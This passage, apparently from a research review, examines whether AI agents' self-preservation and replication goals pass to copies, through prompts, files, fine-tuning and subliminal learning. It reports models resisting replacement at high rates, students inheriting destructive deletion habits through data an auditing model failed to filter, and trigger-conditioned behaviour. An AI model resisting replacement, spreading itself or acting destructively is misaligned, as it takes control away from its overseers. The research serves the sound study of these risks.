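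The self-preservation rate is the share of decisions in which a model both kept the old system when it was the old one and installed the new system when it was the new one. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning.

The researchers then added different sentences to the prompt for two versions of Qwen3-30B.

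| Added to the prompt | Rate, standard version | Rate, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's utility before personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

With nothing added to the prompt, the reasoning version's rate varied widely between runs (standard deviation 14.9 points), so only the instruction to accept replacement clearly changed it. Still, both versions resisted less when the prompt described the new system as a continuation of the old one. This fits Bostrom's view that, for software, the survival of a particular instance may matter less than the survival of its goal. Migliarini and colleagues found a similar pattern using real models and the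 models' published test scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. An agent might accept shutdown just as readily if it knew that a copy of itself would take over.

When the researchers increased the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, its rate of self-protection fell from 69.8% to 37.9%. More reasoning should have raised that rate if models protected themselves because they had worked out that their goals required it. The drop suggests that instrumental reasoning wasn't the main cause, although models that reason for longer may recognise the test and choose the answer they think the researchers want.

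The models may have just been playing the role in the prompt. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any challenger, including models with lower test scores.

These tests suggest that a single change in wording could make many copies protect themselves, or stop them all from doing so, without anything passing between them. But neither the shutdown test nor the upgrade decisions offered copying as a way to survive, so they don't show how often a copy would derive a goal that favours replication.

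### How to separate inheritance from re-induction

Biologists have a similar problem with birds. Heavy parents may have heavy chicks because they pass on genes for weight or because their nest has plenty of food. To find out which, researchers swap eggs or newly hatched chicks between nests. If the chicks come to resemble their original parents, the cause was already in the egg, and if they come to resemble their foster parents, it was in the nest. Swapping eggs doesn't completely isolate the effect of genes, because a mother also supplies the yolk, including its hormones.

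An equivalent experiment with agents would independently vary the parent's goal, the files the copy receives, the copy's weights and its new circumstances. It could be run in a simulation so that no agent would actually spread.

Researchers would start with agents that have the same weights and place them in different situations, so that some came to pursue a replication-favouring goal and others didn't. They would then copy both kinds of agent. Half the copies would receive their parent's files, and half would receive files of similar length from an unrelated agent without the goal. Half would keep their parent's weights, and half would run on a different model. The researchers would also randomly assign each copy to circumstances that encouraged copying or to neutral ones. Combining these three factors with whether the parent had the goal would give 16 groups.

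The invented scores below show three possible results for copies that keep their parent's weights and receive its files.

| Result | Parent had the goal, neutral circumstances | Parent had the goal, encouraging circumstances | Parent lacked the goal, neutral circumstances | Parent lacked the goal, encouraging circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly inheritance | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Re-induction only | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
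| Both | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If copies inherited their parent's goal, they would keep it even in circumstances that wouldn't normally produce it. With re-induction alone, they would take on whatever goal their new circumstances encouraged, regardless of their parent's goal.

The copies with an unrelated agent's files provide a check. If the weights haven't changed and only the files carry the goal, these copies should score the same whichever kind of parent they came from. If their scores differ by parent, the goal must have reached them another way, perhaps through something the parent left behind in the simulation.

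In a balanced experiment, a factor that changes the average score by d adds d²/4 to the variance. In the last row of the table, the parent's goal changes the score by 0.3 and circumstances change it by 0.4, so they add 0.0225 and 0.04. If switching models changed the score by 0.2, weights would add 0.01. Leaving out chance, the shares would be 31% for the parent's goal, 55% for circumstances and 14% for weights. These shares depend on how extreme the chosen circumstances are, so the researchers should also report the changes in score. They should also check whether the factors interact, since a parent's files might matter only when circumstances already encourage copying.

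The same experiment would estimate transmission fidelity, q. If the two groups of parents differed by 0.6 and their copies differed by 0.3, q would be about 0.5. Shared circumstances couldn't inflate this estimate, because the researchers assigned them at random.

Files can also pass on facts that lead a copy to form the goal itself. A note that the server closes on Friday doesn't mention copying, but a copy that reads it may decide to back itself up. That copy inherited a belief, not the goal. To tell the two apart, researchers could remove statements of the parent's aims from some files and facts about its situation from others. If a copy inherited only the belief, telling it that the server will stay open should remove the goal.

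### A universal goal with no variation

Suppose all the agents in a population have the same weights and face the same threat, and each derives a replication-favouring goal with a score of 0.8. Every agent has the goal, but as with the number of fingers on a human hand, there are no differences for heritability to measure or for selection to act on. This could be so from the first generation, before any agent has left more copies than another.

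Deleting the agents that made the most copies wouldn't make the goal rarer, because their replacements would derive it again. Erasing the agents' memories wouldn't help for long either. Removing the threat or retraining the weights might change every agent at once. Selection could still make agents better at copying themselves if they differed in that skill and passed the differences on.

If only some agents face the threat, the replication goal varies among them, but selection still can't make it more common if their copies end up in random circumstances.

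### When a parent rebuilds its circumstances

A copy's parent may have chosen or changed the circumstances the copy faces. Beavers build dams, and their young inherit the resulting ponds as well as their parents' genes. Similarly, an agent facing shutdown might place its copy on a cheap server that could shut down at any time. The copy would then face the same threat and might decide for itself to make another copy. The replication goal would persist in the lineage even if no parent passed on any text about it.

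Suppose threatened agents score 0.8 and safe agents score 0.2. Let u be the probability that a threatened parent's copy is also threatened, and v the probability that a safe parent's copy is threatened. The copies of threatened parents average 0.2 + 0.6u, and those of safe parents average 0.2 + 0.6v. Dividing the difference by the 0.6 between their parents gives the parent-offspring slope:

b = u – v

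The table starts with half the agents threatened and an average score of 0.5. Each threatened agent leaves three copies, and each safe agent leaves one.

| Copies' circumstances | u | v | Slope | Average score after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Almost all threatened | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Usually like the parent's | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.62 |

The average rises most when almost every copy is threatened. It would reach 0.74 even if all parents had left the same number of copies, and it would then stay there. When copies usually share their parent's circumstances, the rise depends entirely on threatened agents leaving more copies, and the average would rise again in the next round, to 0.68.

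Whether this counts as natural selection depends partly on why the circumstances persist. If parent and copy are both threatened only because the same careless owner runs them, the case resembles Bourrat's example of offspring that grow tall because they settle near food. If the parent's goal leads it to choose the risky server, the goal helps cause the copy to develop the same goal, which makes the circumstances more like an inherited trait. Endler requires some of the resemblance to be independent of a shared environment, which would still exclude this second case.

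A parent must also change its own copies' circumstances more than those of other agents. Suppose agents use up a shared computing budget by copying themselves, and the operator threatens to shut them all down. Then u and v both rise, and the goal becomes more common in every lineage without becoming more heritable.

Assigning copies to circumstances at random would hide the effect of circumstances that parents rebuild for their copies, so researchers would also need a group in which parents placed their own copies. If the slope were 0.8 in that group and zero under random assignment, the rebuilt circumstances would account for all the resemblance between parents and copies. In that case, an operator could remove the goal from every lineage by moving all the copies to secure servers, although the goal would return wherever a new threat arose.

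## Can a goal acquired in context become part of the weights?

If a parent's goal exists only in its text, whoever copies the agent can drop the goal by leaving out the text. That may no longer work after *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples and adjusts its weights to make it more likely to produce similar text. For example, a shop owner might instruct an agent to keep a website running, then fine-tune the model on a year of the agent's work without including the instruction. The new model may tend to look after websites even when nobody has asked it to, and anyone who copies its weights copies that tendency exactly.

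In the formula z = a + kc + e, the instruction raised c, the push from context, whereas fine-tuning raises a, the agent's score without any push.

Experiments on this route have four stages. Researchers prompt a model to behave in a certain way, collect what it writes, fine-tune a model on that output without the prompt, and test the fine-tuned model, again without the prompt. If the behaviour appears, the weights must be producing it. The researchers also need a comparison model, trained similarly on output that lacks the behaviour, because any fine-tuning can change how a model behaves.

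The goal can get lost or altered during fine-tuning, since training data record what an agent did and not what it was aiming at. In its first week, the agent that answered complaints both helped customers and reduced the number of open complaints. A model fine-tuned on that week's work could end up with either goal.

### A persona that moved between models

In April 2026, researchers connected with *The Artificial Self* reported an attempt to move a persona from text into weights. They took a system prompt from Reddit describing an "awakened" AI concerned with recursion and "becoming", much like the personas that had spread among ChatGPT users. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o until its weights favoured this persona. This parent model, running with the persona's prompt and helped by Claude Sonnet 4.5, described what a successor should preserve and produced conversations to match. The researchers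 used these conversations to fine-tune an unmodified GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

One measure of fidelity was a rating test adapted from *Models differ in identity propensities*. A model reads seven identity descriptions, is told that its own identity may be switched to any of them, and rates each from –2 to +2. Its preference for the persona is the persona's rating minus the average of the other six. Without the persona's prompt, unmodified GPT-4o scored –1.08, the parent +0.88 and the GPT-4o offspring +1.38. Llama's score rose only from +0.25 to +0.42, which could be noise with four trials per condition.

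The GPT-4o offspring scored higher than its parent, possibly because the parent had its prompt when it produced the training conversations. The offspring learned from the combined effect of the parent's weights and prompt, while the parent's score of +0.88 came from its weights alone. If this explanation is right, some of the prompt's effect on the parent became part of the offspring's weights.

The researchers also tested whether the parent could recognise itself. For each of 50 questions, the parent, with its prompt, saw its own answer beside another model's and picked the one it took to be its own. A score of about 50% means it couldn't tell them apart.

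| Other model | Parent picked its own answer |
|---|---|
| The parent itself, same prompt | 52% |
| GPT-4o offspring, with the prompt | 58% |
| Llama offspring, with the prompt | 52% |
| GPT-4o offspring, without the prompt | 98% |
| Unmodified GPT-4o, with the prompt | 22% |

The researchers considered the 58% a sign of faithful replication because it is consistent with guessing, but 50 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference. A judge that could really tell the two apart 65% of the time would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in about half of such tests.

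The prompt also seems to account for most of the offspring's success in passing as the parent. Without it, the parent almost always distinguished the offspring's answers from its own. When unmodified GPT-4o had the prompt, the parent usually mistook that model's answers for its own, so a model with no special training passed as the persona better than the parent did. The results also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. Under an earlier version, the parent chose the Llama offspring's answers over its own 74% of the time, apparently because it favoured exaggerated versions of itself.

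Without the prompt, therefore, the offspring still said it liked the persona's description, but it didn't talk in a way that the parent recognized as its own. Neither a stated preference nor a way of talking is an operative goal. The offspring never faced a task in which it could give something up to preserve or spread the persona, and a model trained on conversations that praise recursion might rate a description full of recursion highly, regardless of how it would act as an agent. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* gives another reason to be cautious about such ratings, since it reports that models given an incoherent identity in their system prompt could stably prefer it to coherent alternatives.

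How a model describes itself may still affect its choices. Hao and Ho found that training models to identify with their weights made them more likely to approve of duplicating their own deployment. A test of the persona's goals would have to make spreading the persona compete with another task, and compare the offspring with a model fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary conversations.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

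The persona was visible throughout the training conversations, so the offspring could have learned it by imitation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design. A "teacher" model receives a prompt saying that it loves cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the cat prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says that it loves cats.

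Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, and that the matrix J describes how the model's outputs for some input respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

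δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The product of this change with Δ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

Δ · δ = η|JΔ|²

The right-hand side is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Learning to continue number lists as the teacher does can therefore make the student resemble the teacher in other ways. If the two models start from different weights, they don't share the same J, and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument doesn't prove that any particular trait will transfer. It also applies directly only to a teacher whose weights have changed, so it covers a prompted teacher only if the prompt acts like a small change in weights.

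Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) investigated which similarities between teacher and student matter for transfer. They used small models, mostly with 160 million weights, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. Each student learned from numbers generated by a teacher that preferred a certain animal, while control students learned from numbers generated by a model without that preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did and, in those cases, how much higher the student's probability typically was than its matched control's.

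| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the result in the last row is above chance, so transfer doesn't require teacher and student to share a base model, but it is far stronger when they do. A second family of models, OLMo, showed the same advantage for identical models, with a median rise of 9.6 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the other pairs.

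The advantage disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished lists of numbers. These probabilities carry much more information, including the probability the teacher gives the word "bear" where the word doesn't appear. In a variant of this method, leaving animal names out of the comparison cut transfer sharply, and almost eliminated it from a smaller model into a larger one. Some of this transfer therefore came directly from the probabilities for animal names rather than from a subliminal signal.

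Part of the signal in the number lists was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in the 160-million-weight models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A teacher's preference may thus change which numbers it favours, and a student that learns to favour the same numbers may acquire the preference too.

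The strength of transfer depended on both the teacher and the student. Tang and colleagues paired models from different stages of pretraining and found that they could describe the strength of transfer as the teacher's ability to transmit a preference multiplied by the student's ability to acquire it, with a correction for how close the two stages were. This explained 95% to 98% of the variation within the smaller models. Models that transmitted preferences well were sometimes poor at acquiring them. If the same holds for agents, a goal won't have a single transmission fidelity, because switching a lineage to another model changes both factors.

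Copied agents are well suited to this kind of transfer because, if an operator fine-tunes a copy on its parent's work, the two start from the same weights.

### The trained trait may need a particular context

A trait can be in the weights and still appear only in some contexts. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that named the model as ChatGPT. Under that prompt, 97.9% of the fine-tuned model's answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves, compared with 13.0% under an empty system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. None of these prompts mentioned wolves. The training had changed the model's reaction norm, and an exact copy would inherit that change, but someone who tested the copy under a different prompt might conclude that it had inherited nothing.

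Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In models trained under Qwen's usual prompt, they switched on the additional weights only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and most of the effect remained for cats and eagles. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, because it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer after retraining all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. The two groups used different models and training settings, and neither result shows how common the effect is in ordinary fine-tuning.

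### Habits of action

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) examines agents' choices of action, which are closer to goals than favourite animals are. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher to delete files and accounts when milder options, such as archiving, were available. The teacher then wrote plans for tasks that gave it no reason to delete anything, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. They fine-tuned students on the remaining plans and gave them ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

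When teacher and student were the same 8-billion-weight Llama model, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, up from 1.2% before training. Some of this rise came from fine-tuning in general. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks reached 16.4%, apparently because the short plans in its training data taught it to commit to an action at once.

In another test, agents could look into the problem before acting, and their actions had real effects on simulated files and accounts. The destructive teacher's students still acted destructively first in 24.9% of episodes. The figure was 4.9% for students whose teacher had trained on the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions, and 3.2% for the untrained model. The difference of 20 percentage points between the two groups of students is the best estimate of the effect of the teacher's bias.

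Transfer was unreliable, however. Three training runs of the same-model experiment produced rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the original test. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the average rose by only 9.3 points, and one run in three ended below the untrained model. The students also rarely acted destructively when a task explicitly forbade it, doing so in no more than 3% of trials in nearly every condition.

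Checking the training data offered little protection. A language model that audited 1,200 of the filtered plans removed only one, and students trained on the rest were no less destructive. The filter may even have helped to transmit the trait, because it discarded between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, and the mix of tasks that remained could have contained information about the teacher.

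Dang and colleagues trained another teacher to act destructively only when a trigger phrase was present. Its students did not inherit this behaviour, with changes of no more than one percentage point in either direction. An agent's goal of copying itself when threatened with shutdown is also conditional, so training data collected while the agent was not under threat might not pass it on. But the teacher in this experiment had learned its behaviour less strongly than the others, which may be why the transfer failed.

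### A model of inherited learning

Lin and colleagues used the word Lamarckian for memory files that pass on what an agent has learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this kind of inheritance mathematically. Each individual chooses between two actions, and only individuals that choose the successful one reproduce. If action A succeeds in a fraction p of generations, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose A, because a lineage that always makes the same choice will eventually die out.

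In Lo and Zhao's main example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best behaviour, and the others still behave as if p were 0.4. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt.

Under *Darwinian* evolution, each lineage keeps its behaviour and only the lineages' relative sizes change. Under *Lamarckian* evolution, the outdated lineage also learns. If f is the fraction of its members that choose A, the next generation's fraction is

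f′ = f + λ(p – f)

The parameter λ combines how much individuals learn with how faithfully they pass on what they learn. With λ = 0.1, the fraction rises from 0.4 to 0.42 after one generation, 0.438 after two, and about 0.53 after ten. Under *agent-directed* evolution, the agents also create variants of themselves and, before learning begins, keep the one that an evaluator rates best.

The growth the population loses by behaving suboptimally falls to 1% of its initial level after about 145 generations of Darwinian evolution, 22 of Lamarckian evolution and 6 of agent-directed evolution with one variant per generation. But slow learning can make Lamarckian evolution take longer than Darwinian evolution. With λ = 0.01, it takes 223 generations, because the outdated lineage learns too slowly to adapt quickly but fast enough to stop the better-adapted lineage from replacing it.

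For copied agents, λ can be split into two factors, the share of the gap that an agent closes by learning and the share of that improvement that its copies retain. If agents learn only in context and people copy only their weights, the copies retain nothing, so λ is zero and the Lamarckian model becomes the Darwinian one. Saving memory files or fine-tuning on the agent's work makes λ positive. Lo and Zhao don't separate these two routes, since an inherited behaviour in their model can belong to either an AI model or an agent's configuration.

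They also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Learning and search then move the lineage to that target, and creating more variants only gets it there sooner. Selection still favours whatever leaves more offspring. Developers who fine-tune agents for useful work would usually target something other than the behaviour that leaves the most copies, so training and selection could pull a population of agents in different directions. If training held most of the population at 0.5 in the example, the rare lineage at 0.6 would have an average growth advantage of about 2% per generation and would need roughly 460 generations to make up half the population.

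The model is purely theoretical. It assumes that learning closes the same share of the gap in every generation, but the runs by Dang and colleagues suggest that the amount inherited can vary widely even under the same conditions.

### When a lineage retrains itself

In animals, what happens to the body during life doesn't normally change the genes in eggs and sperm. Biologists call this the Weismann barrier, after August Weismann, who proposed it in the nineteenth century. Agents have a similar barrier as long as their weights stay fixed, because nothing an agent reads or does changes the weights its copies receive. Fine-tuning an agent on its own work removes this barrier.

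Suppose a model scores 0.2 on a replication-favouring goal by default and 0.8 when its instructions encourage that goal. In each generation, the operator fine-tunes the successor on its parent's behaviour under those instructions, which closes 30% of the gap between the default score and 0.8. The default score rises to 0.38, then 0.51, then 0.59. If the copies lose the instructions after the third round, they still score 0.59, and exact copying preserves that score until further training changes the weights. Without the fine-tuning, they would have dropped back to 0.2.

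Retraining also creates differences in weights between lineages that started with identical weights. If half the lineages go through these three rounds and the other half never have the instructions, their default scores will be 0.59 and 0.2 respectively. Weights explained none of the variance in the goal at the start, but they explain all of it once no agent has the instructions, so broad-sense heritability rises from 0 to 1. Selection can then act on the difference even if only the weight files are copied.

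Fine-tuning would make the goal's origin harder to trace. If a copy keeps its parent's goal after receiving an unrelated agent's files, the goal may have been in the original weights, or fine-tuning may have put it there. An experiment that swaps files between agents would therefore also need copies running on the weights from before the fine-tuning.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't plan to preserve its goals. Developers often train a smaller, cheaper agent on the records of a more capable one, as Dang and colleagues point out, and may pass on more than they meant to. When an agent is copied, anyone can tell weights from context by checking which files moved. But over several generations, the same goal may start as an instruction, then appear as a pattern in training data, and end up in the weights. Deleting the instruction would then remove the goal only from lineages that hadn't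 yet been trained on that data.

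## What has been inherited when language models were made to reproduce?

Whether a goal is stored in a model's weights or in text, it must survive many rounds of copying before selection can affect it much. A few researchers have now taken language models, or agents built on them, through successive generations. If the researchers' own program copies a trait from parent to offspring, the experiment can show the effects of inheritance, but not whether agents would pass the trait on by themselves.

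### Models that train their own offspring

In the main experiments of *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), tiny language models copy themselves. Each model writes out a text, which Hintze calls its genome. The text is a program that trains a new model from scratch, and the new model memorises that same text so that it can write it out in turn. This follows the mathematician John von Neumann's plan for a self-reproducing machine, which uses its own description twice. A sealed test environment runs the programs and draws the texts from the models, but it never inspects or repairs a text.

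The first model had about 1.2 million weights and a 1,791-character genome written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and drew 20 offspring texts from each model. The three sets contained 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The other 17 texts had errors, all of them fatal, because almost any change to a program breaks it.

Every survivor was therefore identical to its parent, and heritability cannot be measured without differences. To allow changes that a model could survive, Hintze added about a thousand characters of comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. In one surviving descendant, "ever" had become "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its children carried the mistake, as did all 20 children of one of them.

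For a trait that is either present or absent, the parent-offspring slope is the share of carriers' offspring that have it minus the share of non-carriers' offspring that do. Few models would make the same spelling mistake by accident, so the second share must be close to zero and the slope close to 1. If the true rate of transmission were below about 93%, a result of forty out of forty would occur less than one time in twenty. This is very direct evidence of heredity in a language model, but the spelling mistake affects only what the model writes.

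### What selection improved and what drifted

Hintze next built a deliberately poor copier, with about 27,000 weights, only 5.5% of whose offspring were exact copies. A population of 100 such models competed under a fixed computing budget. A model that used C units of computing for its own training could spend the rest of its budget B on offspring, at a cost of R each, so its number of offspring was

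k = (B – C) / R, rounded down

With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, the founding model could have 24 offspring. The next generation consisted of 100 models drawn at random from all the models' offspring, and those that didn't work left no descendants.

After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. All 88 working models in the last generation carried the same two mutations, one that widened the network and one that made it learn faster. Copying accuracy was therefore a trait that varied, passed to offspring and improved under selection, but it was not a goal. Each model only wrote out its text, and later models made fewer mistakes.

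In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents by how little they trained, without considering whether their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained filled 99 of the 100 parental places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population went extinct one generation later.

To compare traits that are under selection with traits that are not, Hintze added different contents to the genome and followed one lineage for each, always continuing from the fittest child.

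| Content added to the genome | Did selection act on it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A short story that nothing used | No | Over 300 steps it shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 characters and its meaning drifted steadily |
| 100 general-knowledge facts | No | After 300 steps, 26 had changed and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions |
| A table of moves for a block-catching game | Yes | The score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1.0 by step 107 |

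The game involves catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. A player without memory can score at most 0.775, and the lineage passed that mark within eight steps. It adapted quickly because its genome contained an instruction to change about 4 of the table's 64 letters in each offspring. The rest of the genome was much more stable, and on average 16 of a model's 20 offspring matched it exactly outside the table.

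The table is the closest thing to an inherited goal in these experiments. It directs moves towards an outcome, and catching small blocks also led to descendants because the best scorers continued the lineage. But the language model never played the game. It passed on the table's instructions without following them, and the test environment read the table and calculated the score.

In that lineage, selection did not depend on the resources used for copying, and the machinery for copying decayed. One mutation doubled the resources needed to train an offspring, and another left the lineage unable to write three of the twelve letters that the table used. A developer's instruction in such a genome would presumably decay, as the story did, if following it made no difference to how many descendants a model left.

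### When the weights mutate

Hintze also reversed the arrangement, so that the offspring inherits the weights and the model writes the program that copies them with small random changes. A change in the weights passes to every descendant, but an error in that program affects only the model that wrote it and the way it builds its child.

Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The founding model handled half the blocks correctly, and the average rose only to between 57% and 60%, depending on the mutation rate. Mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove them, and at the highest rate most populations died out in what biologists call a mutational meltdown.

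Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. Their weights had changed so that the program's mutating instruction came out as a comment, which the computer skipped. For 20 generations, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent. Although the twelve populations had no contact with one another, nearly all their surviving members disabled the instruction with the same two characters. A researcher who found two of these populations might easily mistake one for a descendant of the other.

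Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations in that test died out. In Hintze's view, a lineage that copies itself perfectly no longer evolves. None of these experiments tested what goals such a lineage would have.

### What a pre-trained model teaches its child

These models had learned little apart from their own genomes. For a more realistic case, Hintze fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small openly available model with 600 million weights, to write out a genome. No genome could hold everything that such a model has learned, so the child started from random weights, memorised the genome, and learned the rest by matching its parent's next-token probabilities on text the parent had generated.

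The genome passed almost intact. Once the child had trained on about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote out worked, and many were exact. Hintze measured the rest of the inheritance by *recovery*, the share of the parent's advantage over guessing that the child attained:

recovery = (child's accuracy – chance) / (parent's accuracy – chance)

After training on two billion tokens, the child recovered roughly a third of the parent's advantage over guessing, averaged over seven standard tests. For example, if guessing scores 25% and the parent 65%, a child that scores 38% has recovered about a third. A fitted curve suggests that recovery would level off at about 41%, but a straight line fits the results just as well, so the ceiling is uncertain. The detailed measurements cover only one generation.

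The child matched its parent most closely on text like the parent's own output, and it kept more of the facts in which the parent had the most confidence. If the same is true of goals, a goal that shows in ordinary writing would be inherited more reliably than one that appears only under threat of shutdown, because the parent's unprompted text would rarely show the second kind.

Hintze did not test goals or preferences. The child may still have acquired some of its parent's preferences, because it learned from full probabilities, and Tang and colleagues found that learning from these can pass a favourite animal from one model to another.

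### Inherited prompts in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of inherited behaviour. In each run, 20 agents solved one multiplication problem with five-digit numbers per round for 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to make a profit. In the other, there was no penalty for wrong answers, but every token of output cost 1.

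When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers' program replaced it by picking a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and having Claude rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model was told how the market paid. In a third condition, without payments, the program removed two agents at random each round and chose parents at random.

| Condition (10 runs each) | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round | Founding lineages surviving, of 20 |
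|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

A comparison without selection is necessary because accuracy seems to have risen even when success did not affect which prompts were copied (last row). This may be because a model asked to vary a prompt tends to make it more elaborate. The rise was large, but not statistically significant in ten runs. In the Price equation, it would belong to the transmission term. The same effect was probably smaller in the market with fines, where fewer agents went bankrupt and so fewer prompts were rewritten. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than under random replacement, while in the market with charges it was significantly lower.

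The program always gave each new agent a version of its parent's prompt, but it did not guarantee that the rewritten prompt would keep the parent's way of working, or that the new agent would act on it. The results show that both happened often enough for selection to work. Every agent in a run had the same weights, problems and rules, so shared circumstances can't explain the results. Only prompts and chance could make agents differ. The weights explained none of the variance, yet selection still moved the average, as it did in the invented population with scores of 0.2 and 0.8.

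Breeders often estimate heritability after selection by dividing the response, R, by the selection differential, S. Pilgrim and colleagues report R, but neither S nor a parent-offspring slope.

These results don't show whether the agents inherited a goal. Some of the evolved prompts set priorities. One from the market with fines reads "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed", and one from the market with charges reads "Silence is mandatory". Where tokens cost money, an agent with the second prompt would probably leave more copies than an agent with the first, so brevity favoured replication although no agent was trying to replicate. But brevity may have been only a habit. Showing that it was an operative goal would have required changing the agents' circumstances, for example by giving them problems that took extra effort to answer briefly, and checking whether they still kept their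 answers short.

The market with charges selected for short answers, and this also lowered accuracy, which the market did not price. Agents that wrote less were less accurate (the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.81). A goal could become common in the same way if it tended to occur with a trait that selection favored.

An earlier experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues review tested something closer to a social goal. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had agents play a game of donating resources for ten generations. The half that did better survived each generation, and newcomers devised their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those using GPT-4o. The experiment had no condition without selection, so the changes may have come partly from how each model tends to rewrite a strategy.

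### Personality scores in TerraLingua

In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents live on a grid where they search for food, exchange messages and leave notes for others. Each run begins with 20 agents and lasts at most 3,000 steps, and each agent lives for at most 100 steps. An agent with enough energy can produce an offspring by itself. All the agents use the same model, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further, and are told in their prompts that they have no set goal.

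The prompt also gives each agent eight personality scores. Seven of them, such as agreeableness and dominance, range from –1 to 1. The eighth, "fertility", ranges from 0.5 for a low reproductive drive to 1 for a strong one. It is the closest thing in any of these experiments to an inherited wish to reproduce. The simulator copies a parent's scores to its offspring. Each score then has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3.

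These rules fix the slope for the scores before any agent has moved. Since the changes average zero, the slope would be 1 if scores had no limits. Limiting scores to between –1 and 1 reduces it to about 0.97 when the parents' scores are spread evenly over that range. The same random changes are large compared with the range for fertility, so the slope is only about 0.78 if the simulator keeps that score between 0.5 and 1. Fertility, the score for reproductive drive, would then be the least faithfully inherited of the eight scores.

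What matters for selection, though, is whether offspring behave like their parents. Suppose that r is the correlation between a score and some behaviour, and that the other influences on that behaviour are unrelated in parent and offspring. Then

slope for behaviour = r² × slope for score

If a score is inherited with a slope of 0.97 and has a correlation of 0.9 with behaviour, the behaviour is inherited with a slope of 0.79. If the correlation is 0.3, the slope for the behaviour is only 0.09, even though the simulator has copied the score just as well.

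The paper reports neither this correlation nor whether average scores shifted over the generations. If fertility scores governed reproduction, agents with high scores should have left more offspring and the average should have risen. One set of runs removed the scores, which shows how a population does without them but not whether an agent with a higher score behaves differently from one with a lower score. The paper calls the evolution of personality "extrinsic", meaning that the simulator imposed the mechanisms of variation and selection.

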